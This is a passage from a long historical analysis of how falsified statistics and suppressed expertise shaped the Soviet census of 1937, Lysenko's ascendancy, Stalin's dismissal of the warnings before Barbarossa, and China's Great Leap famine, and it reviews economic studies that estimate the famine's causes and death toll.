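The manipulation was small compared with the gap of 1937. *The Soviet Population and the Censuses of 1937 and 1939* (Davies, Harrison, Khlevniuk and colleagues, 2018) concludes that Stalin and Molotov were persuaded to accept a disappointing result with fairly minor changes. Stalin told the congress that officials of the old Gosplan who had expected annual population growth of 3 to 4 million were indulging in fantasy "or worse", although he had claimed 3 million himself in 1935. Sautin kept his job until 1940 and was never arrested.

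Foreign opinion may have been one reason for the adjustment. The suppression of the 1937 results had raised doubts abroad about Soviet strength. *Time* magazine thought that Moscow had timed the release of the new figures to dispel those doubts in London and Paris during negotiations over a pact.

Stalin saw the true total in February 1937, but planners, local governments, scholars and the public did not. District authorities in Moscow had been asking for their results when the census was annulled. The state even kept information from its own enumerators, forbidding workers in defence industries to tell them accurately where they worked or what their trade was. Stalin rejected a proposal for a census in 1949, and the first postwar census did not take place until 1959. Russian archives released the surviving 1937 data in 1990.

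### Lysenko's theory of heredity

Statisticians were at least able to count the population in 1937 before the state suppressed the results. In plant breeding, the state came to block the experiments that would have shown that a theory it supported was wrong.

Trofim Lysenko was an agronomist from a Ukrainian peasant family who became famous for vernalisation. Winter wheat normally needs a cold period before it will flower, so farmers sow it in autumn. Lysenko moistened and chilled the seed so that farmers could sow it in spring. The effect is real, and farmers knew of similar methods before him. But in 1929 he declared that the treatment might also raise yields, and he later claimed that it could permanently change a plant's heredity, turning winter wheat into spring wheat. Geneticists held that plants inherit their traits through genes, which chilling the seed does not change in this way.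 Lysenko denied that genes existed. According to Soyfer (2001), he also denied that plants of the same species compete with each other or that viruses reduced potato yields.

To find out whether vernalisation raises yields, a researcher would sow treated and untreated seed of the same variety on neighbouring plots, repeat this in many places over several years, and check whether the difference exceeded the ordinary variation between plots. Lysenko based his early claims on plantings of a few hectares (TheCollector, *Trofim Lysenko*). He then had collective farms try the method and report their results on questionnaires (David Joravsky, *The Lysenko Affair*, 1970). The farm chairmen who filled them in had no training in experiments and knew which answer Moscow wanted.

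Questionnaires like these can show a gain from a treatment that does nothing. Suppose that 1,000 farms try it, and that by chance the treated field does 15 per cent better on half of them and 15 per cent worse on the other half. If every farm with a good result returns the form but only a third of the others do, the average reported gain is 7.5 per cent, even if every report is truthful. Borinskaya and colleagues (2019), in *Lysenkoism against Genetics*, write that Lysenko rejected statistics as such and that the achievements he reported were often imaginary.

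In 1936 the plant breeders Petr Konstantinov and Petr Lisitsyn and the geneticist Doncho Kostov published the results of proper tests. In several years of trials at dozens of sites, vernalised wheat had yielded on average hardly more than untreated wheat. Lysenko replied that farm practice would sweep away such data, along with the scientists who clung to them. He already had Stalin's support. Stalin had called out "Bravo, Comrade Lysenko" during a speech Lysenko gave in 1935.

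Lysenko's main opponent was Nikolai Vavilov, the first president of the Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences, who had travelled to some fifty countries and built a large collection of seeds for breeding. In the 1920s the government had supported geneticists generously because it expected them to help agriculture. But breeding a new variety takes years, and *Exploring the nature of science through courage and purpose*, a case study of Vavilov, attributes his fall largely to Stalin's impatience with the pace. Lysenko promised results by the next harvest. He became president of the academy in 1938, after the police had arrested both men who had held the post since Vavilov. The police arrested Vavilov in August 1940. A court sentenced him to death, the state commuted the sentence to imprisonment, and he died in a Saratov prison in January 1943.

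Soviet geneticists kept working and arguing until the academy met in August 1948. Stalin had read and edited Lysenko's main speech. On the last day Lysenko announced that the party's Central Committee had approved it, and several opponents immediately recanted. The authorities then stopped the teaching of genetics, closed laboratories and replaced textbooks. Over the whole campaign, more than 3,000 biologists lost their posts or went to prison. Lysenko dominated Soviet agricultural science until 1964.

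### What Lysenko cost

Popular accounts often blame Lysenko for mass starvation. A photograph caption in Huxley's *Revelations in science*, for instance, states that political faith in his pseudoscience "led to mass famine". The dates don't fit the Soviet famine of the early 1930s. Lysenko rose to prominence in the middle of the decade, and forced procurement, collectivisation and poor harvests account for that famine without him. (Chinese officials adopted some of his methods in 1958, but under a different government and alongside many other errors.)

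Lysenko's damage to Soviet biology is much better documented than his effect on harvests, and there is no reliable figure for the grain lost because of him. The biologists Richard Lewontin and Richard Levins, who were sympathetic to Marxism, compared Soviet and American yields in 1976 and found no clear damage from his ascendancy. But tractors, fertiliser and weather also affect national yields, so a modest loss could easily go undetected in such a comparison. Farms certainly wasted seed and labour on vernalisation. The larger loss was probably in crop varieties that breeders would otherwise have developed, which can't be measured from harvest figures.

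### The warnings before the German invasion

Hitler signed the directive to invade the Soviet Union on 18 December 1940, while the two countries still had a non-aggression pact. On 29 December Soviet military intelligence in Berlin reported that he had ordered preparations for war, which it expected in March. More warnings came from agents in the German air and economics ministries, from the spy Richard Sorge in Tokyo, and from Winston Churchill, who told Stalin in April about German tanks moving east. Soviet observers also followed the build-up along the border.

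Stalin thought that Hitler would not attack before he had dealt with Britain, and that the British were trying to draw the Soviet Union into the war. His officials knew he believed this. Filipp Golikov had run military intelligence since July 1940, after Stalin dismissed Ivan Proskurov. In *What Stalin Knew* (2005), David Murphy, a former CIA officer, portrays Proskurov as having told Stalin things he did not want to hear, and Golikov as having learned from his dismissal not to do the same.

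In his report of 20 March 1941, Golikov set out several possible German plans, including one close to the real one, an attack by three army groups towards Leningrad, Moscow and Kiev. He also passed on a prediction that the attack would come between 15 May and 15 June. But he concluded that Germany would most probably attack only after defeating Britain or making peace with it, and that talk of war that spring was disinformation from British or perhaps even German intelligence. A reader who trusted this conclusion could ignore the good information in the rest of the report.

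His count of German troops also made the danger look smaller. On 31 May he reported 120 to 122 divisions facing the Soviet Union, 122 to 126 engaged against Britain, and 44 to 48 in reserve. That made at least 286 divisions, when Germany had little more than 200. Most of the extra divisions were in the figure for Britain, so a heavy concentration in the east looked like an even split.

German deception gave Stalin further reasons to wait. German officers spread the story that the troops in Poland were resting and training for a landing in England, out of range of British bombers. On 13 June the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, published an article hinting at such a landing and then had the newspaper confiscated, as if he had let slip a secret. According to other rumours, Hitler was preparing an ultimatum, perhaps for Ukrainian grain or Caucasian oil. Barton Whaley argued in *Codeword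 Barbarossa* (1973) that the deception left Stalin too sure of German intentions, and that the ultimatum story was especially effective because it explained the troops on the border and led him to expect a warning before they moved.

On 17 June the head of state security, Vsevolod Merkulov, forwarded a report from the source in the air ministry that Germany had finished its preparations and could attack at any time. Stalin wrote an obscenity on it and called the source a "disinformer". The Germans attacked five days later and destroyed about 1,200 Soviet aircraft on the first day, most of them on the ground.

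The accurate reports arrived among false ones, and many of the sources that proved right had earlier given dates that passed without an attack. Sorge reported in May that war might come at the end of the month, but also that the danger might pass for that year. Gabriel Gorodetsky, in *Grand Delusion* (1999), stresses that British intelligence, which had no wish to please Stalin, also expected Germany to use its army to extract concessions. It concluded only in June that Germany would invade. Stalin's expectation of an ultimatum was therefore reasonable for much of the spring.

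Stalin's response to this uncertainty is harder to defend. He didn't need to be sure of an attack to disperse his aircraft or let his border armies man their defences. He feared that an alert might provoke Germany, as Russia's mobilisation had helped to start the war of 1914, and he allowed one only in the last hours before the invasion. Murphy's evidence matters most here, because a less frightened intelligence chief could have told Stalin plainly that war might be coming, even if he couldn't prove it.

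### Why better information would not have been enough

Stalin had access to the truth in each of these cases. He received the census total within five weeks, the wheat trials had been published, and his intelligence services delivered the warnings. Another accurate report would have made little difference to the census, because the government objected to the number itself. One might have made some difference in June 1941 if it had come from someone Stalin did not suspect of working for the British or the Germans.

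Protecting Lysenko did more lasting harm to the state's knowledge than suppressing the census. The 1937 population figures survived in a locked archive, where a later leader could have found them. No archive could have shown a leader in 1955 what two decades of ordinary plant breeding would have achieved, because scientists had not been free to do the work. The German invasion showed within hours that Stalin had been wrong to dismiss the warnings of 1941, but he could ignore statisticians and geneticists indefinitely, because neither a population shortfall nor a poor variety of wheat would force him to admit a mistake.

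## How false harvest reports led to famine in China, 1958–1962

China's Communist government, in power since 1949, ran the countryside on the Soviet model. From 1953 the state was the only legal buyer and seller of grain, and it gave each province a procurement quota that depended partly on the harvest it expected there. It also merged peasant farms into larger and larger collectives. As in the Soviet Union, overstating the crop raised the amount villages had to deliver, but in China local officials competed to overstate it.

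### The campaign against caution

In 1956 the Communist Party invited intellectuals and the public to criticise its policies, and the next year it punished those who had done so. On 8 June 1957 it announced that it had found a nationwide anti-Communist plot and that about 5 per cent of the population were "rightists", according to the Association for Asian Studies' *China's Great Leap Forward*. Local officials felt obliged to identify 5 per cent of their own ranks as rightists. They gave at least half a million people that label, many of whom went to labour camps.

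Two months later the party treated complaints of hunger in much the same way. *China's Great Leap Famine* (Schmalzer, 2019) describes an article in the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, called "Grain Problems and Thought Problems". In one county of Shanxi province, 90 per cent of collective farmers had complained that they were short of grain, but after "education and discussion" only 10 per cent still thought so. The newspaper blamed the complaints on selfishness and criticised local officials who wanted to leave the peasants a little more to eat.

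In November 1957 Mao Zedong declared that China would overtake Britain in fifteen years. Two of his most senior colleagues, Zhou Enlai, the prime minister, and Chen Yun, who worked with Zhou on economic planning, had argued for slower growth. At a series of conferences in early 1958, Mao attacked them until they confessed to excessive caution. Pan Fusheng, the party leader of Henan province, was also cautious and lost his post. Ke Qingshi, who supported Mao loudly, joined the Politburo. Fan and colleagues argue that these rewards and punishments taught officials throughout the party to agree with Mao.

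### Record yields and untested methods

The Great Leap Forward began in 1958. The party combined the collective farms into about 26,500 "people's communes", each with thousands of households, and told them to raise output very quickly. On 8 June a commune in Henan claimed a record wheat yield, and other places soon claimed larger ones. Officials called these records "sputniks", after the Soviet satellite, and measured yields in jin (half a kilogram) per mu (a fifteenth of a hectare).

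| Date in 1958 | Crop and province | Jin per mu | Tons per hectare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 June | Wheat, Henan | 2,015 | 15.1 |
| 18 June | Wheat, Hubei | 4,353 | 32.6 |
| 30 June | Wheat, Hebei | 5,103 | 38.3 |
| 22 September | Wheat, Qinghai | 8,585 | 64.4 |
| 12 July | Rice, Fujian | 3,275 | 24.6 |
| 5 September | Rice, Guangdong | 60,437 | 453.3 |

China's average grain yield that year was about 1.6 tons per hectare. In 2023, a demonstration field of modern hybrid rice in Sichuan set a record of 18.8 tons per hectare, according to the Hunan Provincial Government's *China's Hybrid Rice Output Sets World Record at 1,251 Kg Per Mu* (2023). The Guangdong claim was 24 times that record, or 45 kilograms of rice on every square metre.

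Some officials faked the crops as well as the numbers. When Mao toured the countryside, villagers transplanted crops into the fields along his route to make the fields look extremely dense. The official news agency published photographs of grain supposedly thick enough to hold up children. In Bo county, Anhui province, the party committee ordered a reference book on the record yields claimed that year and circulated it widely, according to an account in the China Unofficial Archives by a former official who helped review it.

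The provincial totals were exaggerated too. Fan and colleagues compare what 22 provinces reported for 1958 with later figures for their real harvests. The table gives the figures for eight of these provinces, in millions of tons.

| Province | Real harvest | Reported harvest | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shandong | 12.3 | 50.0 | 307.8% |
| Henan | 12.7 | 35.1 | 177.5% |
| Hebei | 8.4 | 22.5 | 168.6% |
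| Anhui | 8.9 | 22.5 | 154.2% |
| Hubei | 9.9 | 22.5 | 128.0% |
| Jiangsu | 11.1 | 22.5 | 102.7% |
| Sichuan | 22.5 | 45.0 | 100.4% |
| Jilin | 5.3 | 6.0 | 13.4% |

Hebei, Anhui, Hubei and Jiangsu all reported exactly 22.5 million tons, or 45 billion jin. Four different harvests are unlikely to have weighed the same round number, so the provinces were probably copying a target or each other. Jilin, whose strength was heavy industry, exaggerated least, presumably because its leaders had less to gain from a grain record.

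The false yields also seemed to confirm farming methods that nobody had properly tested. Officials in the cities sent out pamphlets telling peasants to sow far more seed and plough much deeper. The advice on sowing came from Lysenko's claim that plants of the same species do not compete with each other. They do, and the crowded seedlings stunted one another. Peasants normally ploughed 15 to 20 centimetres deep, but the new rule was 33 to 66. In some places they had to dig a hole the size of a swimming pool and pour all their seed grain into it. A campaign killed sparrows because they eat grain, but sparrows also eat insects, which then multiplied. Peasants often knew better and ignored the pamphlets when they could, so the total damage is hard to estimate.

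### From false harvests to empty villages

The government announced a harvest of 375 million tons for 1958, nearly twice the 195 million of 1957. It cut the figure to 250 million in August 1959 and to 200 million in 1979. In *China's Great Leap*, An, Li and Yang (2001) suspect that even the 200 million figure is partly a guess.

The leaders thought they had more grain than they could use. Mao proposed sowing less so the soil could recover. Liu Shaoqi, who became head of state in 1959, imagined growing grain on only a third of the farmland, using another third for other crops and trees, and leaving the rest fallow. Communal kitchens served free meals, and survivors remember eating contests.

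The government also thought it could spare workers from farming. In 1958 it moved 16.4 million rural workers to the cities and put many others to work building dams or making iron in backyard furnaces. The agricultural workforce fell by 38 million in a year. A former commune official in Henan remembered 1958 as "a year of bumper crops without a bumper harvest". With fewer people to harvest it, some of the crop rotted in the fields.

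The table combines figures from An and colleagues with net exports from Fan and colleagues.

| Year | Harvest (million tons) | Procurement (million tons) | Grain left per rural person (kg) | Land sown to grain (million hectares) | Net exports (million tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 195 | 46 | 273 | 134 | 1.9 |
| 1958 | 200 | 52 | 268 | 128 | 2.7 |
| 1959 | 170 | 64 | 193 | 116 | 4.2 |
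| 1960 | 143 | 47 | 182 | 122 | 2.7 |
| 1961 | 148 | 37 | 209 | 121 | −4.5 |
| 1962 | 160 | 32 | 229 | 122 | −3.9 |

The most damaging decisions came in 1959, when the harvest fell by 15 per cent and the state took more grain than before. Fan and colleagues give a smaller rise in procurement than the table does, between 10 and 14.5 per cent. According to An and colleagues, the state's share of the crop rose from 24 per cent in 1957 to 38 per cent in 1959. Rural people had about half a kilogram of grain each per day, roughly as much as rural Ukrainians had in 1932, and they needed some of it for seed and animal feed.

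The 4.16 million tons of grain exported in 1959 would have fed about 20 million people for a year at 200 kilograms each. The reduction in sown area probably caused a larger loss of grain. Sown area fell by 12 million hectares between 1958 and 1959, and at the 1959 average yield that land would have produced about 18 million tons. The real loss may have been lower, because this estimate assumes that the land was of average quality and that enough people remained to farm it.

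Hunger then made the next harvest smaller. Food supplies fell from more than 2,100 calories per person per day in 1957 to about 1,500 in 1960. In villages a few miles from Beijing, people who had survived the first shortage were too weak to plant or harvest. *The Great Leap Forward*, the published version of Li and Yang's 2001 paper, attributes 61 per cent of the fall in output to excessive procurement and to the transfer of workers and land out of grain farming.

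### Why nobody corrected the figures

Beijing had no regular source of information that could contradict the harvest reports, because the grain markets were closed, the press and the statisticians were under political control, and local officials staged what visitors saw.

Some evidence contradicted the official harvest reports. Time reported that the Chinese government cut grain rations in the cities just after announcing the record harvest. The officials who managed the state's grain stocks must have known that the extra grain had not arrived. In 1959, a few local officials reported shortages to Beijing. The central government expressed concern and told them to find solutions themselves. Several months later they replied that the problem was under control, although the famine had become worse. Beijing had asked the same officials whether they had succeeded, which made it easy for them to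 end the matter with another false report.

Journalists could have checked the reports independently, but they were afraid too. Lu Baoguo, a reporter for the state news agency Xinhua, saw corpses in the ditches from a long-distance bus in late 1959. He did not write about them because he had seen what happened to people who told the truth. Foreign scholars had little information. As late as 1969, the American economist Dwight Perkins concluded that few people, if any, had starved outright.

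### The Lushan meeting

The party's leaders in Beijing began to learn about the problems, and in early 1959 they relaxed some policies. They could have gone further when they met in July and August at Lushan, a mountain resort.

Peng Dehuai, the defence minister and an old comrade of Mao's, gave him a private letter there. Peng praised the achievements of the Great Leap, warned of exaggeration, waste and fanaticism, and attributed the mistakes to inexperience. He blamed no individual and did not mention famine. Mao took the letter as a personal attack and made the other leaders choose between him and Peng. They sided with Mao and condemned Peng as a rightist, and the party kept Peng under house arrest until the Great Leap was over.

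Peng was right about the exaggeration. On 22 August the government cut the official harvest for 1958 by a third, from 375 to 250 million tons. But the correction did not protect officials who gave honest figures for 1959, because the party had begun a new campaign against "right deviation". Peng had lost his career as a minister over a polite private letter, so county secretaries had good reason to keep quiet.

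The campaign also stopped local experiments that might have saved lives. In the spring of 1959 Ma Longshan, the party secretary of Guangshan county in Henan, tried to relieve hunger by giving households their own output quotas. He put Zhang Fuhong, another county official, in charge of the trial. After Lushan the party condemned such quotas, and Ma claimed they had been Zhang's idea. In November Ma and other officials beat Zhang repeatedly over several days, and he died.

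### Xinyang

Guangshan was in Xinyang, a prefecture of 8.5 million people where the famine was especially severe. Much of what is known about Xinyang comes from *Tombstone*, a history by the Chinese journalist Yang Jisheng. Yang told the writer Ian Johnson that the party's files on the famine were basically intact and that he had consulted twelve provincial archives.

After Lushan, the leaders of Xinyang asked each county to forecast its 1959 harvest, and no county wanted to give the lowest figure. The forecasts added up to 15 million tons. Zhang Shufan, the head of the prefecture's administration, and several colleagues asked for new forecasts, and the total fell to 7.5 million tons and then 3.6 million. Zhang expected between 1.5 and 2 million tons, and the actual harvest was about 1.6 million. He had given the provincial leaders his estimate, which displeased them, and he lost his position.

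The province told Xinyang prefecture to deliver 480,000 tons. That was about 15 per cent of the 3.2 million tons the prefecture eventually claimed to have grown, but nearly 30 per cent of its actual harvest. Officials at lower levels then added to the quota. According to An and colleagues, Guangshan county harvested 88,392 tons, but officials there reported 239,280 and collected about 62,500.

The quota was even harsher in Huaidian, a Guangshan commune with 36,691 members. Its officials reported a harvest of 23,050 tons of grain, but the real harvest was 5,955 tons. The county set the quota at 6,000 tons, about a quarter of the reported harvest but slightly more than the entire real one. Officials took 5,185 tons, leaving 21 kilograms per person, or about five weeks' food at normal rations. Between September 1959 and June 1960, 12,134 members of the commune died, a third of its population.

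Officials accused peasants of hiding the missing grain. In Huaidian they beat more than 3,500 people, and 558 died during the beatings. Li Ruiying, who led the prefecture's women's federation, visited a model commune and found that its record yields were fraudulent and its members were starving. She asked Lu Xianwen, the party secretary of Xinyang, for 105 tons of grain. He refused and called her a right deviationist. Her replacement, Wang Binglin, also reported the hunger and got into trouble. He then helped to fake evidence of hoarding by organising a public meeting that produced heaps of rice husks covered with a thin layer of grain.

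Many other officials knew the truth. Jia Xinyuan, the first secretary of one commune, had noticed that only 40 per cent of the 200 local men who reported for military service met the minimum weight. He also knew that 100 or 200 people had died in a single day. He set out three times to tell the county but turned back each time because he was afraid of becoming a "right deviationist". Then he went home and continued the search for hidden grain.

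The prefecture's leaders also stopped the news from getting out. They told local officials to keep hungry villagers from leaving. The Xinyang post office confiscated 1,200 letters that begged for help, according to Michigan Public (2012). When postal workers in Guangshan found an anonymous letter to Beijing about the deaths, the police began hunting for the writer.

Two officials from the party's central supervision committee investigated in early 1960. In May, according to the South China Morning Post's *Xinyang was not only place*, they put the number of "abnormal deaths" at 700,000. The party leader of Henan later admitted to more than a million. Yang estimates that one person in eight died. By autumn Beijing had arrested the chief of one county, but Lu was still in his post. Lu eventually received a three-year sentence for dereliction of duty.

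### The reversal

According to Fan and colleagues, Mao first received a report on Xinyang on 24 October 1960, five months after the investigators had their figure. Historians dispute how much he knew before then. He wrote in response that "bad people took power" and that feudal forces were sabotaging socialism. Like Stalin, who had explained shortages in much the same way, he blamed local enemies when central policy was also at fault.

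But Mao did look for other sources of information. He sent senior colleagues to the provinces and asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and report back. The guards had less reason to protect provincial leaders because they did not owe their jobs to them.

Liu Shaoqi spent two months of early 1961 in his home area of Hunan. Fan and colleagues write that he understood only then how far officials had inflated the yields and how widely people were starving, and that other leaders understood this afterwards. The government had already reduced procurement in 1960, though it offered no famine relief. In 1961 it cut procurement again and imported 5.8 million tons of grain. It closed the communal kitchens, divided the communes into smaller working units and sent millions of workers back to the villages. The harvest did not pass its 1957 level until 1966.

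At a party conference in early 1962 Liu attributed 30 per cent of the disaster to nature and 70 per cent to human error. Mao lost influence for a time. For many years, however, the state called the famine the "three years of natural disasters". The weather was bad in 1959 and 1960, but it does not explain why officials set quotas larger than a commune's entire crop.

### Counting the dead

Published estimates of the number of deaths range from fewer than 4 million to 55 million. Most are between 15 and 46 million.

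The simplest method compares official death rates. The economist Sun Yefang gave the national rate as 10.8 per 1,000 in 1957 and 25.4 in 1960, which implies about 9 million excess deaths in 1960, according to The New York Review of Books. Fan and colleagues compare each year with the average for 1955–57 and estimate about 1 million excess deaths in 1958, 4.1 million in 1959, 10.1 million in 1960 and 2 million in 1961, or roughly 17 million in total. The total depends heavily on the death rate chosen as normal. China had about 650 million people, so raising the normal rate by 1 per 1,000 lowers the estimate by about 650,000 deaths for each year of the famine.

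Official registers also missed many deaths, so demographers have checked them against censuses and a survey that asked women about the children they had borne. The survey indicates how many children were born each year, and the censuses how many people were still alive later. Using these sources, Ansley Coale estimated 27 million deaths, and Judith Banister and Basil Ashton's group each estimated about 30 million. Peng Xizhe estimated 23 million from the records of fourteen provinces.

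Higher figures come mostly from local documents. Yang estimates 36 million deaths and, separately, a shortfall of 40 million births, which readers sometimes confuse with deaths. The historian Frank Dikötter estimates at least 45 million deaths, including those from overwork or violence. Critics object that he generalises from scattered archival reports, and that data on deaths by age do not support so high a total.

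The mathematician Sun Jingxian puts the death toll at only 3.66 million. He argues that many peasants who moved to the cities in the late 1950s remained on their village registers, so officials counted them twice. When the government later sent millions of people back, many did not register in the villages. In his view, these registration errors made the population seem to fall by millions. The registers did have these faults, but his total is hard to reconcile with the deaths in Xinyang. The prefecture had little more than 1 per cent of China's population and lost about a million people in seven months, more than a quarter of his total for the whole country.

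## What Beijing knew: tests of the information explanation

Local officials in China lied about the harvests of 1958 and 1959. It is harder to tell how many deaths the lies caused. Mao might have taken the grain even if he had known the truth, and a slow planning system might have taken too much even where officials reported honestly. Economists have tried to separate these causes by comparing which provinces lost the most people, how much grain each one gave up, and who made the decision.

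### Enough grain on average

Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, used data on 19 provinces with 77 per cent of China's population. They first asked whether the countryside as a whole still had enough to eat after the state had taken its share. From official harvest figures that statisticians had corrected after Mao's death, they subtracted the grain that the state procured and did not sell back to the villages, then converted the rest into calories.

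The table lists their results beside Fan and colleagues' nationwide estimates of excess deaths. A harvest mostly feeds people during the following year, so each row pairs a harvest with the next year's deaths.

| Harvest | State's share of the crop | Calories left per rural person per day | Excess deaths in the following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 15% | 2,802 | about 1 million |
| 1958 | 19% | 2,842 | 4.1 million |
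| 1959 | 24% | 2,329 | 10.1 million |
| 1960 | 19% | 2,168 | 2.1 million |

Meng and colleagues estimate that the average person, across all ages, needed 1,871 calories a day for heavy work and healthy growth, and 804 to stay alive. By this estimate, the countryside had almost three times as much food after the 1959 harvest as its people needed to survive. The state would have had to take 73 per cent of the crop to reduce the average food supply per person to the survival level.

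The survival figure is very low. Meng and colleagues base it partly on the Minnesota Starvation Experiment, an American wartime study in which, by their account, the lowest intake was about 900 calories a day. The volunteers averaged about 1,570 calories and still lost roughly a quarter of their weight in six months. The calculation also counts all the grain left in the villages as food. If a fifth of it was wasted or used for seed and animal feed, the average for 1959 would fall from 2,329 calories to about 1,860, just below the standard for heavy work.

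Even so, millions of people would not have died if everyone had eaten 1,860 calories every day. Some villages must have had far less than others, or eaten well in the autumn and had nothing left by spring. The last two rows of the table support this. The villages had less grain per person after the 1960 harvest than after the 1959 harvest, yet deaths fell by almost four-fifths. Many of the weakest had already died by then, but the government had also begun to send grain to the places that needed it.

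### Why productive regions suffered more

Meng and colleagues found that during China's famine, a province that produced 10 per cent more grain per head had about 1.4 per cent more deaths. In normal years, a province's grain output per head had no clear relation to its death rate. In a famine under market conditions, one would expect most deaths in regions that grow little food, because people there have to buy it.

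Inflated harvest figures could have produced this result if the provinces with the most deaths had also exaggerated the most. Meng and colleagues therefore calculated what each province should have harvested from its weather, soil, land area and rural population, using a formula fitted to years outside the Great Leap. They also checked the pattern in 511 counties by counting how many people born in each year were still alive in the 1990 census. Counties with better conditions for grain had lost more of the people born around the time of the famine.

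Political zeal did not explain the pattern either. The measures of zeal included cuts in grain land, growth in steel output, the use of communal kitchens and the scale of the 1957 purge. The more productive provinces were, if anything, less zealous. These measures are rough, cover only 17 provinces and do not capture differences between neighbouring counties. The main sample also leaves out Sichuan, the most populous province and one of the worst affected.

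Meng and colleagues blame the way Beijing set procurement quotas. The government wanted all the grain beyond what peasants needed to eat and plant, so it took a larger share from richer regions. It set the quotas at the start of the year and collected the grain in October and November. Officials often needed more than a year to verify a harvest, so in practice they based the quotas on harvests from two or more years earlier.

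A simplified example shows how such a system can starve people in the best farming regions first. Suppose the government expects a harvest of 400 kilograms per head in a rich region and 250 in a poor one, and wants to leave everyone 220, so it sets quotas of 180 and 30. Then the harvest falls 20 per cent short everywhere. The rich region harvests 320 kilograms per head, hands over 180 and keeps 140. The poor region harvests 200, hands over 30 and keeps 170.

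In both regions,

grain kept per head = 220 − (expected harvest − actual harvest).

Meng and colleagues call the difference in brackets the production gap. The same percentage loss makes a larger gap where the government expected a larger crop. A false forecast can also widen the gap. If officials in the rich region had promised 450 kilograms, their quota would have been 230 and the region would have kept 90. The villagers would then be 130 kilograms short of the intended 220, 80 because of the crop failure and 50 because of the false forecast.

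In the example, the state collects 210 kilograms from every pair of villagers, one in each region, whatever the weather. To leave everyone 220 kilograms after the crop failure, it could take only 100 from the villager in the rich region and would have to give 20 to the one in the poor region. Its net receipts would fall from 210 to 80, so it would have to cut city rations or exports, or use its reserves.

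### How many deaths fixed quotas explain

Meng and colleagues estimated the real production gaps by projecting each province's harvest from two years earlier forward at its recent rate of growth. They compared these gaps with death rates between 1954 and 1964. Where the gap was close to zero, their model predicts 10.3 deaths per 1,000 people, about the actual rate just before the famine. Larger gaps generally went with more deaths. They estimate that fixed quotas account for 42.6 per cent of famine deaths. The estimate falls to 32.4 per cent when they control for political zeal, and is 43.2 per cent when they also control for changes that affected every province in the same year.

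Most of this effect came from the gap being larger in some provinces than in others. The average gap during the famine was only 14.9 kilograms per head, and the model predicts almost no extra deaths if every province had faced that average.

The estimate combines the effects of seizing the grain and of being slow to send food back, since a government that didn't know the size of the harvest would have done both, and the data cannot separate them. However, the estimate largely leaves out the false reports. Meng and colleagues calculated both the expected and the actual harvests from weather, land and population, so the exaggerated claims of 1958 do not directly affect the gaps between them. Their 32 to 43 per cent is therefore closer to an estimate of the effect fixed quotas would have had if the figures had been honest but outdated.

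Fixed quotas may also help to explain the Soviet famine, which was likewise severe in good farming regions. But Markevich and colleagues found that provinces with a larger share of Ukrainians had higher death rates even after accounting for grain per head, so quotas are unlikely to be the whole explanation there.

### Ambitious provincial leaders

Some provincial leaders also had personal reasons to hand over too much grain. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) compared provinces by their leader's rank in the party's Central Committee, which had full members and lower-ranking alternate members. Full membership brought much more power and status, so an alternate member had a lot to gain from impressing Mao. A full member could rise further only by joining the Politburo, which had only about 20 members, most of them veterans of the party's early years, the Long March or guerrilla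 warfare (Farley, 2011, *Displays of Loyalty…*, a blog post about the study).

Kung and Chen reported that provinces under alternate members had an excess procurement ratio about 3 per cent higher than provinces under full members, and 1.11 more excess deaths per 1,000 people. In a province of 30 million, that would mean about 33,000 more deaths. They concluded that political rank alone could explain 16.83 per cent of the excess death rate.

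That figure is no longer safe to use. The American Political Science Review's *Expression of Concern* (2023) warns that the article may contain errors that make its core findings "unreliable", including wrongly compiled indicators and inaccurate descriptions of its statistical models. Kung and Chen say the original data are unavailable, so nobody can rerun the original analysis.

Some other evidence supports the idea that ambition made leaders take more grain. *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung 2014) compared leaders who ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate membership. The difference in procurement between these two groups was three times the average difference between all full and all alternate members. Kung suggests that this may explain why Mao promoted some radical but lower-ranking full members shortly before the Great Leap, as an example to the others.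 The journal's notice refers readers to this article and to a 2014 critique by Dali Yang, Huayu Xu and Ran Tao for a discussion of the earlier errors.

Meng and colleagues treat career incentives as an addition to their own explanation. But even if both estimates were sound, adding 16.83 per cent to their 32 to 43 per cent would not give the total share of deaths explained, because the estimates come from different models and the same death could count in both.

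A provincial leader could have reported the true harvest to Beijing and still taken too much grain. In practice, though, meeting the quota would itself have misled Beijing by making the province appear to have enough grain.

### Grain that left and grain that went back

In a preliminary draft, Fan and colleagues tried to infer what officials knew from what they did with the grain, which a 1958 rule change made possible. Until then, Beijing decided how much grain each province collected, sent away and sold back to its own villages. From 1958, Beijing set only the net amount each province had to send out or would receive, and provincial officials decided how much to return to the villages.

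Beijing couldn't easily track what the provinces did with their grain, because local officials ran the granaries. Li Xiannian, then a vice premier in charge of economic planning, later said these officials often used the stocks without telling the central government. We would expect Beijing to have taken less grain from the worst-hit provinces if it knew about the famine, and provincial leaders to have returned more to the villages if they knew.

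Fan and colleagues tested this with provincial data from 1954 to 1966. They measured the severity of the famine in four ways: the fall in the harvest, official death rates, the number of people in the 1990 census who were born in each year, and deaths of young children, taken from a 1988 survey of about 460,000 married women. The table gives the results for the first measure, in tons for each 100 tons that a province's harvest fell below its 1955–57 average.

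| Year | Change in grain sent out of the province | Change in grain returned to villages |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | −28 | +22 |
| 1956 | −29 | +26 |
| 1958 | −3 (not significant) | +13 |
| 1959 | +4 (not significant) | +15 |
| 1960 | −4 (not significant) | +11 |
| 1961 | −12 | +5 |

After poor harvests in 1954 and 1956, Beijing took much less grain from the affected provinces, but it did not do so in 1959 and 1960. In 1959, provinces with higher official death rates even sent out more grain. Provincial officials, by contrast, returned more grain where the harvest had fallen further, and their stocks fell.

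The evidence about the provinces is a little weaker than Fan and colleagues suggest. When they use official death rates, the 1959 result for returned grain is only marginally significant, and it loses significance once they control for the share of party members in each province. Villages would also have needed some grain back as seed and feed wherever officials had taken too much. A larger return, though still far too small, therefore shows that provincial leaders knew of a shortage, but not necessarily how many people were dying.

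The rule change also complicates the comparison with earlier years. Under the new system, Beijing fixed transfers based on 1957 levels and expected provinces to manage food shortages themselves unless there was a catastrophe. Transfers might therefore have responded less in 1959 than in 1954 even if the central government had been equally well informed.

### Rigid quotas or false reports

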